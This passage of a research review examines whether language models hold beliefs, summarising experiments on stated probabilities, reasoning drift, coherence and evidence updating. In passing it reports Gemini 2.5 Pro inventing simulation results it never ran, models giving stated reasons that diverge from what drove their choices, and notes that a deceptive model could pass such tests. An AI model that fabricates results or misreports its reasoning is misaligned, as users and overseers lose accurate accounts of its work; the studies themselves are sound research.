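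Σ *q* × (expected value of the action) − *C*(*q*).

The sum runs over the possible actions, and the penalty *C* allows for an agent that is inconsistent, cautious or reluctant to depart from a habit. The only assumption Yamin and colleagues make about what the agent wants is that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease. If that value could also depend on other details of the patient, any behaviour would count as rational.

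They derive two tests from this. The first requires the stated probability to contain all the information about the patient's condition that shows up in the model's decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of a disease, 30 of them turn out to have it, and in a separate run the model diagnoses it in 40 of the 100. If the stated probability left nothing out, about 12 of those 40 would have the disease. If 17 of them do, along with 13 of the other 60, then the model distinguished between patients to whom it had given the same probability. Yamin and colleagues write that such models must "know more than they say".

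The second test is that decisions must change with the stated probability. The researchers sorted the reported probabilities into five groups from lowest to highest and recorded how often the model chose each action in each group. A model passes if the actions can be ranked so that, as the stated probability rises, its choices shift steadily towards those worth more when the patient is ill. This test is needed because an agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first test. Its actions would contain no information for its reports to leave out.

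The experiment used four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, and it gave its decisions and probabilities in separate conversations. To measure any failure on the first test, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision and calculated how much the squared error fell.

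| Model | Average fall in error when the decision is added (95% interval) | Tasks where decisions clearly moved with the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical check of the first test. The failures were largest for heart disease, where the decision reduced the error by 16.3% on average. On the second test, decisions clearly moved with the report in nine combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker form of the condition, and the last, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, violated even that.

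Yamin and colleagues describe the failures of the strongest models as small, but whether they are small depends on how the stated probabilities are used. In the example of the 100 patients, adding the decision reduces the squared error by only 5%, from about 0.21 to 0.20. Yet the diagnosed patients are almost twice as likely to have the disease as the others (43% compared with 22%). A doctor who saw only the stated probability of 30% would miss this important difference.

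A model can fail the first test without withholding anything. It may round its estimate to 30%, or its estimate may vary by chance between runs, and in either case the decision can add information that the report lacks. Smolin and Wilder's method partly deals with this by inferring the belief from many answers. When they repeated the test with the inferred belief in place of the reported one, the remaining failures were below 5% on their relative scale for the most capable models. That figure is probably too favourable, because they had inferred the belief partly from the decision they were checking.

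Passing both tests would show only that, on the cases tested, nobody could distinguish the model from some agent that believed its report. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. They also found that models that did well on these tests did not always obey the rules of probability, so a model can act on its reports even when those reports are not coherent.

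### Beliefs of a model and of one running instance

An instance is a model together with the text in its context window. All instances of a model share its weights, so they should have similar beliefs about most things. But in a game of Werewolf, an instance that has written three paragraphs casting suspicion on a player may judge that player differently from one that has written three paragraphs defending them.

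Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without being told to settle on a number. The researchers then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. Typically, about half the variance among the 25 answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those differences would account for a standard deviation of about 7 points, and chance variation after the reasoning for another 7.

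In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and put all 16 prompts after each one. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece. This suggests that the weights fix a rough belief and that an instance develops its own version of it as it reasons. The experiment used only two models, neither among the strongest tested, so how much of the belief comes from the weights and how much from the reasoning could be quite different in other models.

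The distinction matters for the objection that models are too unstable to have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Taken too far, this reply could be used to dismiss every contradiction between conversations. The experiments support a more moderate version, in which an instance should agree closely with itself and roughly with other instances of the same model.

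Goldstein and Levinstein also consider that the model may have stable beliefs but say different things in different sessions, perhaps to please different users. Smolin and Wilder's prompts cannot test this, because they don't include a user's opinion for the model to go along with.

### Stated reasons and "superficial belief"

A model's stated probability is a fairly good guide to its decisions, but its stated reasons are less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking it. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most to their choice. The study covered GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

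Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 in favour of A and safety contributes 1.6 in favour of B. By this estimate, the model will probably choose B, mainly because of safety.

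On new problems in three subject areas, these estimates predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Predictions that gave every attribute the same weight were 11% less accurate. But the attribute that a model named matched the estimated main reason only 61.0% of the time, and even a model that just named any advantage of the option it chose could often have matched the estimate, because each option was better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other.

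Some of the mismatches reflect near ties between attributes. The named attribute differed from the estimated one in 42% of cases when two attributes contributed almost equally, but in only 11% when one clearly dominated. Freedman and Toni tested which better explained the model's choice by taking 314 problems on which the two disagreed and removing one attribute from the description. Removing the estimated main reason changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the reason the model had given. The models' stated reasons were therefore somewhat informative about their choices, but less so than the reasons estimated with a simple formula.

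Freedman and Toni call the pattern "superficial belief". The name comes from superficialism, Schwitzgebel's view that believing a claim depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and not on internal workings. They apply the term cautiously because the tasks are artificial and they did not check whether the priorities connect to anything else the models believe.

The weights seem closer to preferences than to beliefs. A weight of 0.8 on safety reflects how much the model values safety relative to efficacy, not the probability it assigns to any claim. The poor match between the weights and the model's stated reasons therefore does not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict decisions well. A model might report its estimate of a risk accurately and still give a poor account of why the risk mattered to its choice.

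### When speaking is the only way to act

All these experiments compare a model's statements with its decisions, but the decisions are also text. When a model chooses "Recommend screening for CKD" from two options, no patient is screened as a result. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that chat models have no clear distinction between action and utterance. If a person says they trust a bridge but refuses to cross it, the refusal is a reason to doubt what they said. If a chat model's statement conflicts with its decision, it is not obvious which shows what the model believes.

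The same paper adds that researchers do not know what models want. Given any two of belief, desire and action, one can often infer the third. An animal's desire is usually safe to guess from hunger or fear, so researchers can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food or danger is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain.

Smolin and Wilder reduce the second problem by writing the goal into the prompt. If a model is told that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, researchers know which goal it ought to pursue. This works only if the model adopts that goal, which weaker models do imperfectly. Yamin and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing for almost any goal, but they can therefore rule out fewer explanations of a model's behaviour.

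Goldstein and Levinstein answer the first problem by pointing out that people also do many things through text. They see no reason why a person who only ever sent and received text should lack beliefs. They add that coding agents now break a goal into steps, edit files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Beliefs about the state of the code are a natural explanation for this behavior.

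This answer is convincing for agents but weaker for multiple-choice questions. An action is good evidence of belief because it turns out badly if the belief is false, whether or not it involves moving a limb. For example, if an agent deletes a backup because it believes the file is a duplicate, and the file is the only copy, its work suffers. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, choosing the wrong letter doesn't affect anything the model does next. They recognise that their method still needs to be tested on tasks longer than a single decision.

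Agents raise additional difficulties. Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set agents' goals, that current agents typically start each session without memories of earlier ones, and that the tendencies that post-training produces may be shallow and sensitive to the prompt. User-set goals are arguably an advantage for studying belief, however, because knowing an agent's goal makes it easier to infer a belief from its action.

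### Whether successful prediction is enough

A simple kidney-disease calculator could add up points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, and recommend screening when the probability is above whatever threshold a doctor enters. That single probability would predict every recommendation without error, so the calculator would do better on Smolin and Wilder's medical test than any language model, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient.

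The most obvious difference between the calculator and the strongest language models is range. The calculator cannot judge a Werewolf player or forecast an experiment, and it would need a new program to handle a bet. The models do all three from ordinary descriptions, and a formula fitted in two domains predicts their decisions in a third. This makes it more useful to treat the models as believers, and for an interpretivist, having beliefs is mostly a matter of being usefully treated as a believer. Wilder takes a similar view, based on the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if maximising expected value according to some set of probabilities. We can then call those probabilities the person's beliefs.

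A representationalist would not be satisfied, because two systems could behave identically and differ completely inside. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a model that is only a giant table of stored replies. If someone filled the table with GPT-5.6 Terra's answers, the same hidden number would predict them equally well, although the table would contain no estimate of anything. Real models have to compute their answers because they could not store a reply to every possible patient profile. Researchers would have to look at the activations to find out whether the computation includes something that represents the probability of disease. Smolin and Wilder see their work as complementing that research, since it specifies the behaviour that an internal state would have to explain. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that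 the models have beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder's results do help with a question that the truth probes left open. Friedman and Duede objected that a probe trained on true and false sentences cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, which may change with the practical stakes. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes, making a missed case from 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one number per case still predicted the decisions of the most capable models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were also close to the ones in its instructions, so its estimates probably didn't shift much with the stakes. This is better evidence of belief than any list of true and false sentences could provide. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and a lawyer who accepts a client's innocence for the sake of a trial might also give a steady estimate if the stakes were hypothetical.

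## Twenty Questions: whether a model holds one consistent view through a conversation

Smolin and Wilder asked each of their questions once, in a separate prompt, so most of their results provide little evidence about whether a model's view lasts through a conversation. Two experiments from 2026 tested this with the guessing game Twenty Questions. One player has a secret target, the other asks yes-or-no questions, and each answer narrows what the target can be. In the first experiment the model had the secret target, and in the second it guessed and reported how probable it found each candidate.

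### Contradiction and silent drift

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model a list of ten numbers or ten words and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked the questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model for its target's position on the list, from 0 to 9. The main game continued without this exchange, so the model could not see which targets it had named before. Each position is a single token, so for some models the researchers could also read the probability of each of the ten targets.

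A model contradicts itself if no target fits all its answers, as when it says its number is below 50 and later says it is above 60. It drifts silently if the copy names a polar bear early on and a panda later, while every answer so far is true of both, so the other player cannot detect the change.

| Model | Numbers: turns on which the target changed | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Words: turns on which the target changed | Words: games with a contradiction |
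|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

(The paper's formula for contradictions counts games without one, but its discussion treats lower figures as better, and the table follows the discussion.)

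The target changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o never contradicted itself but often changed its target, so a consistent transcript is poor evidence that a model has a fixed target in mind. The rates are rough because they seem to come from about 20 number games and 40 word games per model, many of which shared their opening turns. They also include changes that the model's own answers made necessary. If the copy names 47 and the model then says that its number is even, the next copy must name another number to stay consistent with the game.

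Training could reduce drift without making the answers more coherent. Luo and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-14B with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it gave when first asked for its target. The share of turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Training it to predict the right reply to the question about its target lowered the share of games with a contradiction to 14% but hardly reduced drift.

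### Why the target changes

A model's answers may drift because it never stored a choice. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model with access only to the public conversation cannot both leave more than one secret word possible and always answer consistently with the word it chose. Suppose the game so far fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The right reply is yes if the model chose "jazz" and no if it chose "fuzz". But the model reads the same text in either case, so its probability of saying yes is the same. Reasoning before each reply does not help, because standard chat interfaces discard it afterwards.

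The proof assumes that the same opening could have led to either word. A model that always chose "jazz" after a particular opening could recompute that choice at every turn. Luo and colleagues set their non-reasoning models to pick the most probable token each time, so those models could in principle have done this. These models' drift therefore reflects how they behave as well as what they can store.

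To test memory directly, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game of Hangman after four turns and copied it several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked it about five candidates that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest. Four open models passed in 2 to 12% of games, and in 76 to 100% when they were given private notes to rewrite after each turn. Even with notes, Qwen3-32B passed only 18% of the time when it played a patient with a secret illness.

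Choosing a secret word is a poor test of belief about the world. A model's weights can record that Paris is in France, but they don't make "jazz" the right answer in the game. A model that fails the game may therefore still have settled views on geography. The failure is more direct evidence against its statement that it had chosen a word.

Some contradictions also come from ordinary mistakes. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o think of an object and compare it with others, for example by weight or length. The model contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and reached the limit of 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. This share rose only to 21% when they named the target at every step, and to 27.5% when they also gave the correct rankings of the objects. Huang and colleagues blame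 the lack of a stored target, but these results show that most of the failures had some other cause, such as errors in comparing objects or following the format.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, separate consistency from skill by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. A model cannot choose a wrong option, so the researchers can test whether its belief stays the same as the conversation grows. They found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures. Keeping a view and reasoning correctly from it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

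### Three rules for probabilities

Researchers can also test consistency without asking for a secret, by checking whether a model's probabilities for related claims obey the rules of probability. In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three of these rules before turning to the guessing game. They used questions about future events instead of the game itself. These are answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations:

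| Rule | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a set date: 35%. It does not: 88%. |
| Monotonicity | A claim is never more probable than something it implies | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 60%. At least 75%: 80%. |
| Extensionality | Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan: 3%. A death toll in "four figures": 10%. |

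Each violation allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who treated the first pair of answers as fair prices would pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if China acts, and 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $1.23 to receive $1.

Filbry and colleagues tested ten sets of questions for each rule on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B. When they asked each question in a new conversation, the answers to more than half of the sets broke the rule for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in one conversation, violations fell sharply for all three models, to 3 of 30 sets for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

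The high rates overstate how incoherent the models are, because even small deviations counted. The answers were also randomly sampled, so the same question might have got 50% once and 55% the next time. A monotonicity set had six questions and failed if one pair was reversed. Some supposedly equivalent questions also differ in meaning. A court can block a voting rule temporarily without striking it down, and a death toll of 20,000 is at least 1,000 but is not a four-figure toll. Gemma gave a probability of 20% to at least 1,000 deaths and 10% to a four-figure toll, which is coherent if it read the questions literally.

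The low rates within a conversation are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model that has already answered 0.35 can subtract that from 1 when given the negated question. This shows that it can connect the two questions and keep its answers consistent, but not that it had a settled forecast before the first question.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured the size of the violations and compared it with random variation. They used 160 texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels, and asked each question in a separate request. Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, missed normalization by 0.064 on average. Repeating questions suggested that random variation alone would produce a miss of about 0.013, so it did not account for most of the error. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, because it gave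 each label slightly too high a probability.

For Qwen3.8-27B, the error was 0.122 when the model wrote out the probability and 0.293 when the researchers calculated it from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. On average, the first method gave sums that were too high and the second gave sums that were too low. Some of the incoherence must therefore come from the measurement method, and a single method can make a model look more or less coherent than it is. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied normalization almost perfectly, so large violations are not inevitable.

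### How close the guesses come to exact answers

In the second version of Twenty Questions, the model guesses an animal and updates its probabilities after each answer. Bayes' theorem gives the exact update, which multiplies each animal's earlier probability by the probability of the new answer if that animal were the target, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose an otter, a dog and a salmon start out equally likely, and the answers show that the animal usually swims and has fur. A model gives these two answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 for the otter, 0.60 and 0.99 for the dog, and 0.99 and 0.01 for the salmon. Multiplying each animal's two probabilities gives about 0.941, 0.594 and 0.010, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the otter a probability of 0.61, the dog 0.38 and the salmon 0.01. Filbry and colleagues compared probabilities calculated this way with those the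 model gave when it judged each animal against all the answers at once. This tests whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other, even if it is wrong about which animals swim.

The game used 40 target animals and allowed up to 20 questions for each. Without reasoning, all five open models soon moved far from the exact answers. By the end, they also gave the right animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than did a program that updated exactly and chose its questions accordingly. Reasoning greatly reduced both gaps in the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

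Reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models without reasoning and written probabilities for models with it, and Li and colleagues found that switching from token to written probabilities more than halved Qwen3.8-27B's normalization error. The protein task provides cleaner evidence. A model reads about invented proteins, the range of measurements to expect from each, and the results of some experiments, then reports how probable each protein is. Because the researchers specified all the probabilities, they could calculate the correct answer.

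In one example, the exact probabilities after a single measurement were 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the exact values with reasoning. Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between exact probabilities *p* and reported probabilities *q* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero when they match. In this example, reasoning reduced the divergence from about 0.32 to 0. With reasoning, the newer models' divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they had seen.

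In a harder version, the exact calculation required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it described a simulation it had not run and invented the results. These were its answers in one case:

| Protein | Exact probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
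| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

This is strong evidence that current models can do the mathematics of belief revision, but weaker evidence about their own beliefs, because the prompt supplied the starting probabilities and the meaning of every result.

Following Bayes' theorem exactly is not always best when the probabilities come from the model itself. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from an exact update. Some came close, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks, which Chen and colleagues take to show that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. For instance, a model might treat two news reports as independent when one copied the other.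 An exact update on that assumption would count the same evidence twice, so a more cautious rule of thumb could give a better forecast. When a model departs from Bayes' theorem, its answers may therefore reflect something that its stated assumptions leave out.

### One believer or many

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a behavioural standard from Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a claim only if it consistently affirms it, or something similar, when asked directly. Large differences between a model's answers in different conversations would count against belief on this standard. But if each session creates a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, each agent could still have beliefs, since separate believers can disagree without either being incoherent.

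This defence works well for the secret word, because a new conversation has no access to a choice made in an old one. It works less well for forecasts, because both conversations start from the same weights and rewording a question adds no evidence about Taiwan. Someone with amnesia who thought a blockade 35% likely yesterday should still put the chance of no blockade at around 65% today. Starting afresh explains why a model cannot check its previous forecast, but not why it makes such a different one from the same information.

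Researchers could learn more by asking each version of a question many times in new conversations and averaging the answers. If the averages for a claim and its negation added up to 1, the weights would seem to support one coherent view, with some noise in the answers from individual conversations. If they did not, the wording would be changing the answer, and treating each conversation as a separate believer would hide that effect. Li and colleagues did a small version of this with Jev, and averaging two answers to each question reduced its normalization error only from 0.064 to 0.063.

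Even a persistent error would not show that a model has no beliefs, since Yamin and colleagues found that models can act on incoherent reports. A miss of 0.06 is compatible with a fairly definite view, whereas the 23-point excess in Gemini's answers about Taiwan makes it hard to say what the model's forecast is. The excess could also lose money for a company that lets many copies of one model place bets. Someone who found both prices could sell the company both tickets, and it would lose 23 cents on each pair, however many believers the copies count as.

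## Coin tosses and predictable updates: whether belief follows the evidence

The last of the five criteria, responsiveness to evidence, requires a belief to change in response to relevant evidence, by an amount that fits the evidence, and to stay the same otherwise. A model's forecasts could obey every rule of probability and still fail this criterion, for example if the model ignored the next day's news. Nobody can say exactly how much a news report should change a forecast about Taiwan, but the correct change in a belief about a coin can be calculated. *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026) therefore studied beliefs about coins in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters.

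### Content and weight

An observer who starts out thinking every bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should give the next toss a probability of heads of

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a forecast of 0.5 for heads, but one more head raises the first forecast to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The two forecasts have the same content (the prediction they make now) but different weights (the number of new observations the prediction is worth). For an ideal observer, the weight is the number of tosses seen.

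To find a model's weight, the researchers vary the old evidence and the new evidence separately. Suppose an ideal observer sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, and 75% of each set are heads. The rule gives a forecast of 61/82, or 0.744. If only 25% of the old tosses had been heads, the forecast would be 0.390 lower. If only 25% of the new ones had been, it would be 0.098 lower. The old tosses therefore count four times as much as the 16 new ones, or as much as 64 new tosses. In general, the researchers fit

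prediction = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ,

where π is the share of heads in the old tosses and κ the share in the *m* new ones. The weight is then

*w* = *m* × *a*/*S*.

A model that squeezes all its probabilities towards 0.5 shrinks *a* and *S* equally, so this habit does not affect its weight.

The researchers set the model's belief in six ways. Four used text: a full list of the tosses, a summary of the counts, a report of the coin's bias from a source with a stated record of accuracy, and an instruction to assume a certain bias. The other two changed the model's activations, one by steering them and the other by copying them from the end of a long list of tosses into a short one. The researchers then read the belief from the model's prediction of the next outcome or from its answer to a question about the coin.

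### What 64 tosses are worth

A list of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts give an ideal observer the same evidence, and both should have a weight of 64. These are the weights in five of the larger models when they answered without reasoning first:

| Model | List, asked for heads in next 100 tosses | Summary, same question | List, asked for probability of heads next | Summary, same question |
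|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across the nine models, the list had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary had the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models did no better. The weights differed from the correct value of 64 by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models, compared with 2.1 in the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

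A simpler comparison avoids the regression. In six models, the researchers chose lists and summaries of 64 tosses that had led to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to each. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In a fifth, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far. The two estimates moved equally only in Qwen3-32B, and its weights in the table show that this equality depended on the question.

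The layout of the tosses also affected how much Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next outcome depended on new evidence. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses, the prediction would rise with the share of heads in 16 new ones with a slope of about 0.20. The model's slope was 0.36 when the new tosses were on their own line and zero when they continued the old line, so in that second layout they had effectively no influence on the prediction.

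The models responded just as unevenly to testimony about a coin's bias. When asked for the expected number of heads, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the reported bias after 16 new tosses. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it gave the same report as much weight as 54 tosses. Only Qwen3-32B both trusted an unreliable source less from the start and dropped the source's claim once the tosses contradicted it, as a sensible observer would.

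The researchers conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and re-estimate the weight of that evidence from the text each time they answer. To test this, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything that came after the list in Llama-3.1-8B. The content fell to 34% of its original strength and the weight to 29%, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view. This fits the researchers' conclusion, but the model might instead have stored content and weight together in the hidden part of the list.

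Writing out the counts restores most of the missing weight. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned first, they counted the old tosses, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. They then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

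These results show that models answering without reasoning clearly fail the criterion, since the form of the evidence should not matter to an observer who understands it. The results are weaker evidence about beliefs formed in ordinary training, because the coin exists only in the prompt. A model that re-reads a list badly may still appropriately weigh what it learned from thousands of documents about Paris.

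### Steering an answer without its evidence

The researchers also steered three models by changing their activations once, at the end of a list of 16 tosses, to shift the forecast as if the list had contained more heads or fewer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the immediate shift was about as large as a real difference in the lists would have produced. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the steered shift remained, compared with 42% of the shift from a real difference. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were at most 24% and 43%. The steered shift persisted when the new tosses were replaced with a passage of the same length about a town library, so it faded because of the new evidence rather than the added text.

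Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34 to 61% of the steered shift and 29% of a real difference. Most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier text, which might make a change to its activations last longer. It also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so its design may not explain the difference.

Most steering experiments on truth directions record only the model's next answer, so they could not have detected this difference. This includes experiments that test whether a model uses its representation of truth. If a steered belief disappears after a few observations, it is weaker evidence that the direction represents what the model believes than if it lasts as long as a natural belief.

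### Updates that nobody should be able to predict

Researchers cannot calculate the right update for a political forecast or a moral question, but they can check a weaker requirement, the martingale property. Under this property, nobody should be able to use a current belief to predict which way the next piece of evidence will move it.

In the coin example, the rule gives a 0.75 probability of heads after two heads in two tosses. Another head would raise it to 0.80, and a tail would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by the observer's current probabilities, the average forecast after the next toss is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, the same as the current forecast. An observer who expected the forecast to rise on average would already have a reason to raise it.

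He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to look for entrenchment, a tendency to move further towards whatever one already believes. They fitted the line

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant,

where *M* is the Martingale Score and should be zero. Suppose reasoning moves a model's forecasts from 0.20 to 0.15 on some questions and from 0.80 to 0.85 on others. The change goes from −0.05 to +0.05 as the starting belief rises by 0.60, so *M* is about 0.17.

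They tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per step, so the effect can build up over a long argument. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072.

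Part of this may come from how the researchers measured belief. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability at every step, including one before the reasoning began. The researchers instructed it to give its own assessment as an independent observer. A positive score could therefore mean that a model had written a one-sided argument that persuaded GPT-4o, whatever the model itself believed. Human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions.

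A positive score can also come from overly cautious initial forecasts. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.7 to events that happen 85% of the time, and 0.3 to events that happen 15% of the time, will tend to raise the first and lower the second as good evidence comes in. The score will be positive and the forecasts will improve. But in forecasting, He and colleagues found that larger scores went with worse Brier scores, which makes entrenchment the more likely explanation there. They have no such check for opinions, where the scores were highest.

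Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers visible. A model's own answers give it no new evidence about the question, so its average probabilities should not change. Yet they drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Putting five separately generated answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift.

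A settled belief was not necessarily more accurate. On a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked once. When it answered repeatedly without the five earlier answers in the prompt, the distribution it produced was right 50% of the time. The instructions included a sample sequence of mixed letters to show the format, and the model may have taken this as a request for variety, although Kim and colleagues say it used the sample only for layout. With the five earlier answers included, accuracy returned to 78%.

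Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for exact Bayesian updating. A model that never changed its forecasts, whatever it read, would get a perfect score of zero.

### Evidence against the current answer

To test whether a model neglects evidence against its conclusions, researchers need problems in which they know how each new fact should affect those conclusions. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated such problems from general rules with exceptions. For example, a model might read that kitylus are normally heavy and that a certain object is a kitylu, and conclude that the object is heavy. A more reliable source might then report that the object is an exception. All the names are made up, so the model cannot rely on what it already knows.

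The benchmark has 900 conversations, in which a model answers again after each new fact. Sadhu and colleagues took the turns where the model had just answered yes, and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the fact defeated it. They call the difference confirmation bias. It was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning for which they could calculate a result. In these figures, "default" problems use general rules and "inheritance" problems use categories within categories:

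| Model | Gap on default problems | Gap on inheritance problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.1 switched from yes to no only 3.5% of the time when given a fact that invalidated its answer to a default-reasoning problem. Leading models also give up correct answers when a user keeps objecting, so a model can underreact to facts while yielding too easily to people.

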